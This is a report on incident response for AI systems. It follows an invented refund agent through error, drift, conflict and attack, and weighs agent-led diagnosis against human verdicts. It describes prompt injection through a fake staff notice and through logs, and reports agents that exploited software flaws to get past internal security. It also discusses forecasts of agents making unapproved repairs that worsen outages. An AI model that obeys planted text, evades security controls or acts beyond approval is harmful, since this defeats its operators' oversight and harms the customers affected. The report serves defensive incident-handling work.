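# Automating incident response for AI systems: confirming an anomaly and finding its cause

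## What counts as an AI incident, and four kinds of cause

AI incident response is the work an organisation does when one of its AI systems causes harm or threatens to. Staff or software detect the behaviour, confirm it, limit the damage, find the cause, repair it and return the system to use. The practice comes from computer security, where teams have handled break-ins and outages this way for decades. This is harder with AI systems because the same harmful output can come from a bug, a change in the outside world, unclear instructions or a criminal, and each cause needs a different repair. People still disagree about how much of the confirmation and diagnosis an automated system could do if it were independent of the system under suspicion.

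### From anomaly to incident

Most of what reaches an incident team is an anomaly, meaning a departure from expected behaviour that a monitor or a person has flagged but nobody has confirmed. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that anomalies can have benign or malicious origins. It defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt. An adverse event, such as a power failure, is one with a negative consequence, whatever its cause. The term "cybersecurity incident" is narrower and covers occurrences that jeopardise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority, or that break or are about to break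 the law or a security or acceptable-use policy.

That last definition fits AI badly. A chatbot that tells a patient the wrong dose has leaked nothing, and nobody has broken in. The definition in the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, from the intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, starts from harm instead. An AI incident, in this sense, is an event or chain of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

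- injury to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Where the harm is only potential, the OECD speaks of an "AI hazard".

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event". The EU's AI Act, which requires reporting of any "serious incident", limits that term to harm that has happened. Most clauses of the definition in California's SB 53 also require harm, but one applies before anyone is hurt. It covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises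 catastrophic risk.

An invented example, used in the rest of this report, shows the difference. An online retailer runs a customer-service agent, a language model that reads customers' messages and uses software tools to look up orders, search the help pages and issue refunds. Company policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. One Tuesday, a dashboard shows refunds at three times the usual rate. This is an anomaly, but it may be harmless, since refunds rise this much every year in the week after Christmas. A clerk checks sixty of the refunds and finds that forty-one were issued more than 30 days after delivery. An agent can tell a customer "I have refunded you" without having called the refund tool, so she also checks the payment ledger and confirms that the money was sent. On a plain reading of the OECD's fourth harm, the retailer now has an AI incident. If the payment processor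 had held the transfers overnight and the clerk had cancelled them, it would have been a hazard in the OECD's terms and a near harm in the database's.

Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of one failure count as one incident or many, so the retailer may have had one incident on Tuesday or forty-one. Anyone measuring what share of incidents a piece of software diagnosed correctly has to settle this first.

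### Where verification and classification sit in the response cycle

NIST's 2012 model of incident response was a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues explain that it suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and teams usually finished with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. Their 2025 version divides the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are ongoing preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover are the response itself. Lessons feed back into the process as soon as someone learns them.

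In practice, a team still moves through recognisable steps. It detects possible incidents by monitoring its networks, software, staff activity and outside suppliers for anything odd. The guidance says the volume of data is generally too high for people to review, and recommends software that filters it down to what a human can read. The team then analyses the incident by correlating records from several sources and estimating how far the trouble reaches. Next, it contains the incident by stopping it from spreading. The retailer, for example, might revoke the agent's permission to issue refunds but let it keep answering questions. The team then removes the cause, which security teams call eradication, and recovers by restoring normal service and checking that the restored system works. Finally, it learns from the incident, ideally before another one occurs.

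Verification means establishing that the flagged event happened and what it did, and it happens twice in this cycle. Analysts verify when they decide whether an adverse event meets the organisation's written criteria for an incident, taking known false positives into account. Responders verify again during triage, the first sorting of incoming reports. Nelson and colleagues recommend a preliminary review to confirm that an incident occurred before estimating its severity and urgency.

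Classification, which assigns a verified incident to one or more causes, corresponds less clearly to any one step in the guidance. Under the guidance, responders should categorise incidents by type, but the examples given are data breach, ransomware, account takeover and denial of service. None of these covers an incident caused by a typo in a refund rule. Root cause analysis, the search for the condition whose removal would have prevented the incident, is a closer match. For that step, the guidance is to reconstruct the sequence of events, identify the vulnerabilities and any attackers involved, and look for underlying or systemic causes.

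Containment should begin before any of this is settled. Microsoft, drawing on the experience of its own response teams, advises containing an AI incident before investigating it, then doing both in parallel once the harm has stopped. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a slide deck from In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause can take weeks and says every AI system should have a short-term containment plan before it goes live. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, writes about catastrophes and places verification between detection and response, but argues that the response should work even when detection and verification work poorly.

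Still, the right way to contain an incident depends on its cause. Responders to a break-in sometimes leave the intruder alone for a while to gather evidence, and Nelson and colleagues describe a trade-off between watching an attacker and restoring service quickly. When there is no attacker, waiting has no such benefit and only delays restoring service. Gruetzemacher makes a similar distinction at a much larger scale. He argues that automatic circuit breakers suit accidents, because cutting the connection stops the trouble, but that an adversary adapts and so calls for planned escalation.

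### Four causes, one set of refunds

The clerk knows that the agent refunded ineligible accounts. She does not know why, and at least four stories fit her ledger.

The cause could be an error, meaning a fault in the model, the code, the configuration or the agent's own decision that can be explained without a change in the world or an adversary. On Monday night an engineer edited the eligibility rule and typed 300 days instead of 30, and the agent applied the rule as written.

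The cause could also be drift, even if nobody touched the agent. Drift is a change over time, not intended as harm, in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, or in the system's behaviour. Suppose the retailer bought a smaller rival in the spring and imported its customer accounts over the weekend. The agent had learned from past cases to be lenient with old accounts that had few returns. This cost almost nothing among the retailer's own customers, because the loyal ones rarely asked for late returns. The rival's returns records did not transfer, so the imported accounts all have empty returns histories. They also have opening dates from years ago, so the agent treats them all as loyal customers.

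The cause can also be a conflict, in which a system faces instructions, goals or other agents that it cannot satisfy all at once. Suppose the finance team has instructed the agent to refuse refunds after 30 days, and last week the customer-retention team instructed it to give customers who threaten to leave whatever they ask for. Each instruction makes sense alone, but when a customer asks for a refund after 30 days and threatens to leave, the agent cannot follow both, and it breaks the finance team's.

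In the last story, the cause is an attack, a deliberate attempt by a person or an outside system to make the AI system fail or serve the attacker. The agent searches the retailer's community forum for policy details. A fraudster posts a message there, disguised as a staff notice, that suspends the return window for the month. The agent retrieves the post and acts on it. This technique is called prompt injection, which means placing text in material that a model reads to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. Honest customers who ask after the return window has closed get refunds too, so the list of recipients does not look like a fraud ring.

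All four causes leave the same entry in the ledger, a well-formed call to the refund tool for an account that should not have received a refund, but their fixes have little in common.

| Cause | Where the refunds came from | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 300 typed for 30 in the eligibility rule | Correct the rule and test it on past orders |
| Drift | A new mix of customers, whose accounts all look loyal | Recover the missing returns records; retrain or re-test the agent on the new mix |
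| Conflict | Two instructions that clash over late customers who threaten to leave | Give one person authority to rank the instructions, and write the ranking down |
| Attack | A forum post disguised as a staff notice | Preserve the post as evidence and remove it; stop the agent from taking orders from forum text; search for other planted text |

A team that picks the wrong row wastes time and leaves the real cause in place. For example, if it deletes the forum post when the retention team's instruction caused the refunds, it will close the case and see the same refunds after the next angry message.

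The four-way split is provisional. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard classification of AI incidents, and official proposals tend to use two categories. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from a NIST workshop, proposes "AI under attack", where someone compromises the security of the AI system, and "misuse or malfunction", where the harm comes from using the system or from its failure. The forum post belongs in the first category and the other three stories in the second. The second also covers a criminal who uses a working model to help make a bioweapon, so both categories include malicious acts. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST's planned revision of its guidance keeps this division, with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

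Brennen divides causes by intent, with data drift and user error among the unintentional ones and data poisoning and backdoors among the intentional ones. Neither her list nor Raunak and Cihon's includes conflict as a cause. She also reports that 95% of 169 incidents from 1988 to 2021 involved no attacker. This is weak evidence about the present because the sample includes only cases that reached the press and ends before companies let language models issue refunds.

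The causes also overlap. An engineer could fairly say that the agent's learned leniency was an error all along and that the imported accounts only exposed it. A fraudster who discovers that the agent pays out in response to threats to leave can send them from fifty accounts, so that the attack exploits the conflict. To handle such cases, some taxonomies allow an incident to have several causes.

Under one recent definition, whether an incident happened depends partly on its cause. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an "SI control incident". "SI", for super intelligence, is the current administration's term for AI. In such an incident, an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its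 operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* interprets this to mean that actions produced by a prompt injection count as instructed. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, but the definition is easy to apply elsewhere. Refunds count as instructed if they follow a mistyped rule or a planted forum post. If they come from the agent's own learned leniency, they are uninstructed, and they make a control incident if they are significant enough. Responders using this definition therefore have to start classifying the cause before they can finish verifying that an incident happened.

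### Why ordinary debugging falls short

When conventional software fails, an engineer reproduces the failure with the same input, traces it to a piece of code, patches the code and reruns the input to check the fix. Microsoft says this mental model has guided incident response for decades, and that AI breaks it because a prompt that draws a harmful output today may draw a different one tomorrow. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), who advise companies on security at Deloitte Italy, point out in *When the Playbook Breaks* that the same malicious prompt can succeed in one session and fail in the next. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop raised the same difficulty, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Investigators therefore rely more on reconstructing events from logs than on rerunning the system.

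Suppose that the agent wrongly grants a certain request one time in twenty, and that each run is independent. Ten reruns will all come out clean about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), and an engineer who stops there will conclude that the complaint was false or that the repair worked. To reject a failure rate of one in twenty at the usual 5% significance level, the engineer would need 59 clean runs in a row for just one phrasing of one request.

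Conventional monitoring can also miss AI incidents, because it looks for crashes, failed logins and odd network traffic, and a wrong answer produces none of these. Meghnagi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that an attacker has manipulated into revealing another user's data. On the network, this looks like any other request with a 200 response code, which means the request succeeded. The retailer's refunds would look just as normal. People report some of the incidents that monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents.

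Looking first for a recent release, as engineers naturally do, can also mislead them. In the refund case, checking releases would reveal the typing mistake and probably the retention team's new instruction, but not the imported accounts or the forum post, because neither involved a deployment. Microsoft traces problematic behaviour to interactions among training data, fine-tuning, the user's context and retrieved documents, and the last two change hourly without a release. It advises teams to expect an investigation to narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect, and to continue responding anyway.

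The effects of repairs are also uncertain. A stricter system prompt or a round of fine-tuning can change behaviour in areas that seem unrelated, so Meghnagi and colleagues want teams to rerun the same set of hostile and ordinary test cases after every fix. Microsoft adds a period of monitoring, because passing the tests once is weak evidence that the fix worked.

All of this depends on records. Meghnagi and colleagues say the minimum is prompts, outputs, tool calls, search queries and the identity behind each interaction. Privacy rules push companies to keep less, and Microsoft acknowledges that minimal logging and short retention limit what investigators can later establish. If the retailer logged the refund call but kept no copy of the forum page that the agent read just before it, and the fraudster has since deleted his post, the clerk has little evidence to tell an attack from a bad decision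 by the model.

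## The case for letting software make the first diagnosis

Even if the retailer had kept every record the clerk needs, someone would still have to read them. Some engineers who run large online services want a language-model agent to do this first. The agent would investigate when an alert fired, and a person would read its findings and decide what to do. The engineers who argue for this in most detail build or sell such agents, and their published figures are self-reported. The incidents they describe are also mostly ordinary software failures, such as stalled servers and broken tests, so applying their results to an AI system that pays the wrong people requires a further inference.

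### Why software should look first

One reason to automate the first diagnosis is the number of alerts. In an interview reported in Stevens (2026), *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, Venkat Ramakrishnan, the president of NeuBird AI, which sells an agent for managing incidents, said that some customers were getting millions of alerts a day when they signed up, and that one ran a 900-person chat channel just to sort incidents. The teams that handle the alerts had stayed the same size or shrunk. A million alerts a day is more than eleven a second. One team's account, published by CNCF (2026), a foundation for open-source cloud software, says its first look at an alert took fifteen to twenty minutes every time, which suggests that an engineer working by hand gets through about thirty in a shift.

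Companies have coped by setting their monitors to raise fewer alerts. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that every alert threshold reflects the burden of waking an engineer. If an agent can check an alert for almost nothing, he says, companies should want far more of them, including for small changes that nobody now bothers to monitor. The retailer's dashboard might then have flagged the refunds when they were 20% above normal, well before they tripled.

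Harm also spreads while people investigate. A refund agent keeps paying while the staff sleep, and much of the money may be gone before anyone logs in. Once they start, though, investigating agents are not much quicker than people. *Claude on call* describes how Anthropic uses its own model to investigate failures in the pipeline that builds and tests its software. The median time from the opening of an incident to the model's first analysis is 14 minutes, close to what the CNCF team needed by hand. The comparison is rough because the two teams deal with different failures. Most of the time saved probably comes from starting immediately, at any hour, and from running many investigations in parallel.

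The need for speed is at least as good a reason for fast containment as for fast diagnosis, because a team can contain an incident before it knows the cause. A diagnosis helps by showing the team the smallest part of the system it needs to pause.

The remaining argument is that an agent with read access can do triage. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026) calls triage a hypothesis search, in which the result of each query determines the next one. In the refund case, an agent might first list how late each refund was. If none came after day 300, it would read the edit history of the eligibility rule. Otherwise, it might check how many of the accounts came from the rival company, search the conversations for threats to leave, and list the documents that the customer-service agent had read before each refund. These records are in different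 systems, but reading them doesn't alter any of those systems.

Metaview's *How we cut engineering triage time by 80% with AI-powered observability* supports this with the experience of a company that adopted an agent. Its engineers concluded that most triage was a mechanical matter of querying the right systems in the right order, though they had assumed it took experience and judgement. But someone has to know the right order, and in practice engineers write it down for the agent. Anthropic's agent has a 617-line guide to investigating a single class of bug, which an engineer built by working through a real incident with the model. These agents therefore largely repeat what people worked out earlier, so I expect them to handle familiar alarms better than failures nobody has seen before.

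### The Kiro team's alarm

Somarouthu is a developer on Kiro, Amazon's AI coding assistant. The team runs the service that sends users' requests to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and others. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because one model's responses were stalling partway through. The monitoring system opened a ticket, and a dispatcher program started a session of the agent to investigate.

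A dip in availability might come from a shortage of computing capacity, a fraud attack, a bad deployment or a badly tuned alarm, and the evidence for each is in different logs and accounts. In the terms used for the refunds, a bad deployment would be an error and fraud would be an attack. A badly tuned alarm would mean there was no incident. The agent therefore had to verify that there was an incident and classify it in the same investigation.

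The team's timeline divides the investigation into five stages: orient, measure, classify, rule out and publish. At 2:46, 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm, the agent posted its diagnosis on the ticket. It had concluded that the stalls were affecting customers and came from either a production bug or capacity scaling. It also recommended a next step and linked each claim to the query behind it. The on-call engineer read the post and typed a one-sentence decision.

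The agent had narrowed the possible causes to two, a bug and a capacity problem, and left the engineer to choose between them. Somarouthu writes that it had ruled out every competing hypothesis, but the two causes need different repairs, so they are separate hypotheses.

A week earlier, the agent had investigated an alarm on another new model that looked like a capacity shortage across the whole model. It matched every error to the record of where the system had sent that request, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two of the isolated groups of servers that the team calls cells. (It is unclear where the other 3.5% came from, since Somarouthu also writes that the remaining cells had no errors.) The concentration of errors suggested that quotas were uneven between cells, and checking that exposed a hidden bug in a system that Kiro depends on. Somarouthu says an engineer could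 have done all of this, but not on a weekend night across dozens of accounts.

The agent needs few permissions for this work. Reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can put controls on the rest. Its access to Amazon cloud accounts is read-only, so it cannot restart a server or change a setting. It works from a library of 107 playbooks, each for one kind of situation, and opens only the one that matches the ticket. After a new kind of incident, it drafts a playbook, which engineers review. When a judgement is ambiguous, the system asks models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree.

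Read-only access limits what the agent can break, but what it reads can still mislead it. Budichenko (2026), in *AI Agents for Incident Response*, lists alert triage and initial analysis among the tasks to trust agents with, but warns of prompt injection through logs. An attacker can get an application to log a malicious command that causes the agent reading the log to leak passwords or customer data. In the refund case, the investigating agent would have to read the fake staff notice on the forum, and it might conclude that the refunds were authorised.

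Somarouthu also reports a failure in how the Kiro agent learns. The team stores each correction and inserts it into every later session, but the program that captures these lessons once accepted whatever text was pending. A false lesson could mislead every investigation that followed. The team has stored hundreds of corrections over thousands of completed runs. These counts don't give an error rate, because engineers may miss a wrong diagnosis, and one correction may cover a mistake the agent made many times.

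### From diagnosis to repair

Other engineers want the software to write the repair as well. LaunchDarkly sells tools for controlling software releases and AI agents, and its *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes three agents it runs in sequence. The triage agent investigates each alert and posts a summary. If it has at least medium confidence that the incident is real and actionable, it also writes a repair plan and opens a ticket. A validator agent rechecks the evidence and the plan against the original alert, then approves the plan, rewrites it, or rejects it and passes the incident to a person. The third agent makes the approved change in a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues review before it takes effect, and asks the on-call engineer to review it.

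Ari Salem, the engineer who wrote the account, says the trick was to keep the agents "from confidently doing the wrong thing". The validator is the main safeguard, but it helps only if it does not make the same mistakes as the triage agent. It also checks only alerts for which the triage agent has written a plan, so if the triage agent dismisses a real incident as noise, only a colleague who reads the summary and disagrees can catch the error.

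Tane wants this arrangement to replace the on-call rota. In his proposal, agents answer every alert and close the false alarms with their reasoning attached. For real incidents, they test several hypotheses in parallel and fix what they can. They page a person only when stuck, and then hand over the evidence they have gathered. He argues that the only valid output of an investigation is a code change, with the evidence attached so an engineer can approve or reject it.

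That works for the mistyped refund rule, which is fixed by correcting 300 to 30, but it works less well for the disagreement between the finance and retention teams, because an agent cannot resolve that by editing an instruction.

### How often the agents are right

The speed figures do not show how often the diagnoses are correct. Anthropic says that its model identifies the root cause within four minutes in the fastest cases, but that it does not always get it right the first time. Resolve AI, another company in this business, warns in *Building agents for on-call and incidents?* that teams building their own agents cannot tell 50% accuracy from 90% without measuring it. It recommends checking whether the agent finds the right cause, whether it reports when it cannot determine the cause, and whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. An agent that reports 90% confidence but is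 right 60% of the time would fail the last check. In a system like LaunchDarkly's, where the triage agent's confidence determines which alerts get a repair plan, such an agent would lead to many bad plans.

LegalZoom found by accident that its incident agent could reach different conclusions about the same incident. Restarts kept triggering new investigations, each without information from the earlier ones, so the agent posted several divergent resolutions and opened duplicate pull requests. The company fixed this by making the agent look for earlier work before it starts and by guarding against simultaneous runs. This stops the duplicates, but it also hides the disagreement, which was useful evidence that at least some of the answers were wrong or incomplete. The Kiro team's practice of asking several models seems better in this respect.

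Tane suggests a test for sceptics. A team picks its noisiest alert, the one everyone acknowledges without reading, and gives an agent read access to the logs, metrics and deployment history. For two weeks the agent posts its triage before any engineer looks, and the team counts how often the engineers conclude something the agent did not.

This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it is a weak test of diagnosis. An alert that everyone ignores is probably almost always false. If it fires fifty times in two weeks and one of those is real, an agent that always answers "false alarm" will be right 98% of the time and miss the only incident. The engineers also read the agent's answer before forming their own, which makes agreement more likely. A better test would include past incidents whose causes the team already knows, and would hide the agent's answer until the engineers had written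 theirs.

### Japan's plan for AI incidents

Most of these systems look after servers and code. The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026; AI-IRS stands for AI Incident Response System), from the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, applies the same idea to AI systems that misbehave. The institute judges an AI system by two properties. Observability is how far responders can follow the system's reasoning, internal state and data flows as it runs. Controllability is how far they can limit the harm it does. If responders can control a system but not observe it, they overreact by shutting down everything, because they cannot find the faulty part.

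To improve observability, AI-IRS would record the system's inference history, where its models and training data came from, and its interactions with outside services. For a system that retrieves documents before it answers, the record would include the search path and the data retrieved. For an agent, it would include plans, tool use and changes to stored memory. Responders could then trace a bad output to contaminated data, a faulty outside service or a hallucination. The retailer would have a copy of the forum post even if the fraudster had deleted it.

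The institute wants containment to isolate the smallest possible part of the system. Responders might switch to another model, disconnect one outside service or remove malicious training data while the rest keeps running. They would do this through a separate control interface with higher privileges, which the anomaly could not affect. If the diagnosis was right, the retailer could cut off the forum search and let the agent keep issuing ordinary refunds.

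The institute also proposes an "AI as an Incident Judge", which would infer the causes of an incident from these observations and decide how far the damage reached and how to limit it. It would store what it learned to respond faster next time. In one scenario, a company's model gives wrong instructions to a business partner because someone retrained it on mislabelled data. The incident response AI finds the mislabelled data in the training logs, and a policy engine isolates the affected parts and restores the model before any person intervenes.

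The institute calls AI-IRS a conceptual framework and its scenarios hypothetical, and it leaves detailed procedures to later guides. Some supporting pieces are further along. For example, the G7's cybersecurity group has published a shared vision for a machine-readable list of an AI system's components, but the institute notes that such a list does not cover how the system behaves when it runs. The judge would have to distinguish an attack from an error, and the scenarios assume that it succeeds.

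### What is left for people

Engineers who run incident-response agents in production usually still want people involved. They mainly argue that software should gather the evidence and narrow down the causes before a person starts work. They leave people to write and review the playbooks, take over when the agent is stuck, and approve repairs. In a setup described by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the agent edits the code and opens a pull request, but a developer must approve the change before it reaches customers.

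How much approval to require is less settled. After running an agent in production for a year, Microsoft still thinks people should review irreversible, high-consequence actions. It adds that if every meaningful action needs approval, people are still operating the system one click at a time. An agent could reasonably pause the retailer's refund tool on its own, because that is easy to undo. Demanding money back from forty-one customers is harder to undo, and the person who approves it has to judge a diagnosis without having done the investigation.

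## The case for leaving the verdict to people

Other practitioners want people to do more than approve a finished diagnosis. They think software can raise the alarm and collect the evidence, but a person should decide whether an incident happened, what caused it and what to do next. Published guidance mostly divides the work this way already, but seldom gives reasons for doing so.

### What current guidance gives to people

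The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is a detailed guide for security teams from a project of the standards body OASIS. Its table of responsibilities covers five activities, from declaring an incident to writing the post-mortem report, and four roles, all held by people: the incident commander, the AI engineer, legal and compliance staff, and communications staff. The engineer does the technical investigation and is accountable for it, while the commander is accountable for declaring the incident and taking the model offline.

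The coalition suggests using AI to gather data for the first assessment, summarise evidence and draft incident reports. It also lists language-model classifiers among the ways to flag suspicious interactions, but says that people should review what the classifiers flag and that leadership should approve the key stages of recovery. It warns that attackers can target AI forensic tools, and suggests running these tools in isolated environments.

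Its sample playbooks are more specific. One covers training data that someone has poisoned, or tampered with to change how a model behaves. A program scans the dataset for odd labels and shifts in distribution, then a person reviews the anomaly scores and confirms whether poisoning is likely. A longer playbook covers a recommendation system that retrieves items by their tags. An attacker can manipulate those tags to hide or promote products.

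| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Watch new tags for suspicious patterns | Software |
| Decide whether a tag is suspicious | Left open |
| Take the item out of the search index for now | Left open |
| Alert the team that looks after the tags | Left open |
| Review the tags, then remove, revise or approve them | A person |
| Rebuild the index | Left open |
| Log the incident | Left open |

A company could automate all five open steps and still follow this playbook. A person steps in after the temporary removal, which is easy to undo, and before the index is finalized again. The coalition's playbook for poisoned agent memory follows the same order: isolate the suspect records, have a person inspect them, then purge.

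Each playbook starts from an assumed cause, so part of the classification is done before a person sees the case. The prompt-injection playbook first scans user inputs, retrieved documents and agent settings for known adversarial templates, and it ends if it finds none. The fake staff notice in the refund case might not match any template. Someone would then have to notice that refunds were still going out and that the playbook had ended too early.

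Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* organises the work by time instead. In the first hour, the team blocks known bad inputs, turns on content filters or restricts access. Over the first day, it extends those blocks to related variants, using automated pattern analysis to help find them. Repairs at the source take days or weeks. Microsoft wants at least one containment action that the team can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident. Every stage needs an owner and written criteria for starting and finishing it.

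### Judgements that depend on context

Across both documents, the same few judgements keep coming up, and software can help with some more than others.

Scope is the most mechanical question. A program is faster than the clerk at listing every refund issued after the forum post appeared. Intent is much harder to determine. The coalition wants investigators to ask whether an attacker deliberately modified any prompts, and whether the attack was targeted or opportunistic. A fraudster might have written the notice on the retailer's forum, or a moderator might have found last year's holiday policy and reposted it by mistake. The text and the refunds would be identical in either case.

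Whether an output is harmful also depends on its context. Microsoft notes that inaccurate medical guidance carries a very different risk from inaccurate trivia. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of an agent that closes a curtain when its user says "thanks". That is usually a nuisance, but unlocking a front door on the same cue is a serious incident. Microsoft would rate severity by the domain, the people affected, the content and the potential for misuse, as well as the number of records involved. Software can apply weights to these factors, but people have to set them, for example by deciding how serious one wrong medication dose is compared with a thousand wrong refunds.

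Deciding whom to notify takes legal knowledge. All fifty US states have their own breach notification laws, and the EU has separate rules for critical infrastructure, financial institutions and personal data, so the coalition advises companies to consult lawyers.

The last decision is when to restore service. Microsoft wants explicit criteria for ending the monitoring period that follows each stage of repair, but a company still has to choose how much risk to accept. The retailer might reasonably reopen refunds in the week before Christmas with the cause still uncertain, because keeping them closed would cost more than a few bad payments.

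### Evidence outside the logs

A good reason to leave the verdict to people is that an investigating agent can only read what someone recorded. Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators need not only technical logs but also organisational context, including changes to design decisions, the risks the company assumed, and who approved what. Some signals are also spread across cloud providers, business partners and the developers of other applications, so no single organisation sees them all.

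The technical records have gaps too. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and divided a production system into five layers: data preparation, the model, any agent built on it, the servers, and the business application. None of the sources covered monitoring of all five layers, and only eight covered four. An agent that can read the refund tool's logs but not the community forum's may give a confident diagnosis based on incomplete evidence.

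Suppose the retention team's instruction caused the refunds. The log shows the instruction, but the manager who wrote it may have meant it only for three large clients and said so only in a meeting. A human responder can call the manager and ask. An agent could ask the same question by chat, and with access to email it could find much of what people wrote down. Wider access would therefore partly answer this objection, but it would also give attackers more places to plant instructions.

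### Who answers for the decision

Incident teams also want a person others can question about a verdict. A company can switch off a model that made a mistake, but it cannot hold the model responsible. In the Coalition for Secure AI's scheme, the accountable person has ultimate authority over the decision. If the retailer wrongly accuses a customer of fraud, the customer, a court or the board can ask that person to explain. The person could also be an outside investigator.

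This is a good argument for having a named decision-maker, but it doesn't show that people diagnose incidents better. Someone who approves a confidently worded report after thirty seconds adds little beyond a signature. The approver needs the evidence, enough time to read it and the authority to reject the result. Many organisations lack these conditions even without automation. Among the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 30 reported problems with skills or organisation, such as unclear responsibility for monitoring.

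### When the responder makes things worse

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, objected to Tane's proposal to put agents on call. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) treats an on-call agent as an automatic control system, because it takes actions to keep another system healthy. He cites Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller must be more complex if it has to handle more states. An AI agent is complex enough that it might succeed where a simple script would fail, but the same complexity makes it hard to predict. He argues that unexpected behaviour by complex control systems contributes to the worst failures, and gives the Air France 447 crash and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as examples.

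Hochstein also draws on an OpenAI talk about agents that caused security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents got past internal security by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. An employee who did this would seem unreasonable to colleagues. Hochstein expects the behaviour of more capable models to be harder to reason about.

He fears what could happen when a team lets its agents make repairs without approval. This works for many incidents, until the agents meet a failure they cannot handle. They try a repair without paging anyone, make the failure worse, and then try another. When people finally join, they have to understand both the original problem and everything the agents have done, possibly while the agents are still making changes.

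In the refund case, an agent might mistake the attack for drift and retrain the customer-service agent on its most recent decisions, including the improper refunds. The customer-service agent could then learn to ignore the return window, and deleting the forum post would no longer stop the payments.

Hochstein is making a forecast, and he cites no case in which an incident-response agent has done this. The agents in the OpenAI incident were not responding to incidents. He also objects mainly to letting agents act. An agent with read-only access, like the Kiro team's, cannot retrain anything, though its wrong diagnosis could persuade an engineer to. His real disagreement with Tane is about whether an agent will recognise when an incident is beyond its ability. Tane's plan relies on the agent paging a person at that point, and an agent that is overconfident in its diagnoses probably won't.

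### Automation in stages

Naveed and colleagues, who propose a middle course, found that software already does most of the detecting and alerting, while people do much of the work of finding causes. The difficulty their sources reported most often was isolating the root cause across components, which 31 sources mentioned. These findings describe current practice and don't prove that people should keep finding causes, since suitable tools may not exist yet. Systems that respond automatically usually carry out a preset action, such as blocking an output or retraining a model, without first establishing the cause.

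The proposal starts with a catalogue that matches each diagnosed cause, and its severity, to suitable repairs. These might include rolling back a release, isolating a data source, switching to a backup model or asking a person to review the case. At first, software would only recommend repairs. Later, it would carry out repairs that a person had approved, and it would act alone only after the team had shown that its responses were correct. Every response would come with an explanation, an audit record and a way to reverse it, and the team would keep checking whether the problem had returned or the repair had broken something else.

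Suppose the retailer wants to show with 95% confidence that the software chooses a wrong repair less than 1% of the time. If each incident is an independent test, the software must choose correctly 299 times in a row. With two incidents a month, this takes more than twelve years, and the count may have to restart with a new version of the model. The retailer could go faster by planting faults, as Naveed and colleagues recommend for testing diagnosis. It could also set a lower standard for actions that are easy to undo, such as pausing the refund tool, and keep the higher one for actions such as retraining.

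Few monitoring tools today would meet even a modest standard of evidence. Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or approach, 45 included no formal evaluation and only nine reported testing it in live production. Evidence was especially thin for generative AI, where two-thirds of the sources were tool websites.

### What the law requires

The law sets deadlines for some of these judgements in the most serious incidents. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date. But in July 2026 the National Law Review reported that an amending law had moved duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Providers need to check whether the delay covers Article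 73.

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models, with a safety chapter for models that pose systemic risk. Developers may show that they comply with the Act in other ways, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the overview gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

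California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition of a critical safety incident.

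| Rule | Trigger | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
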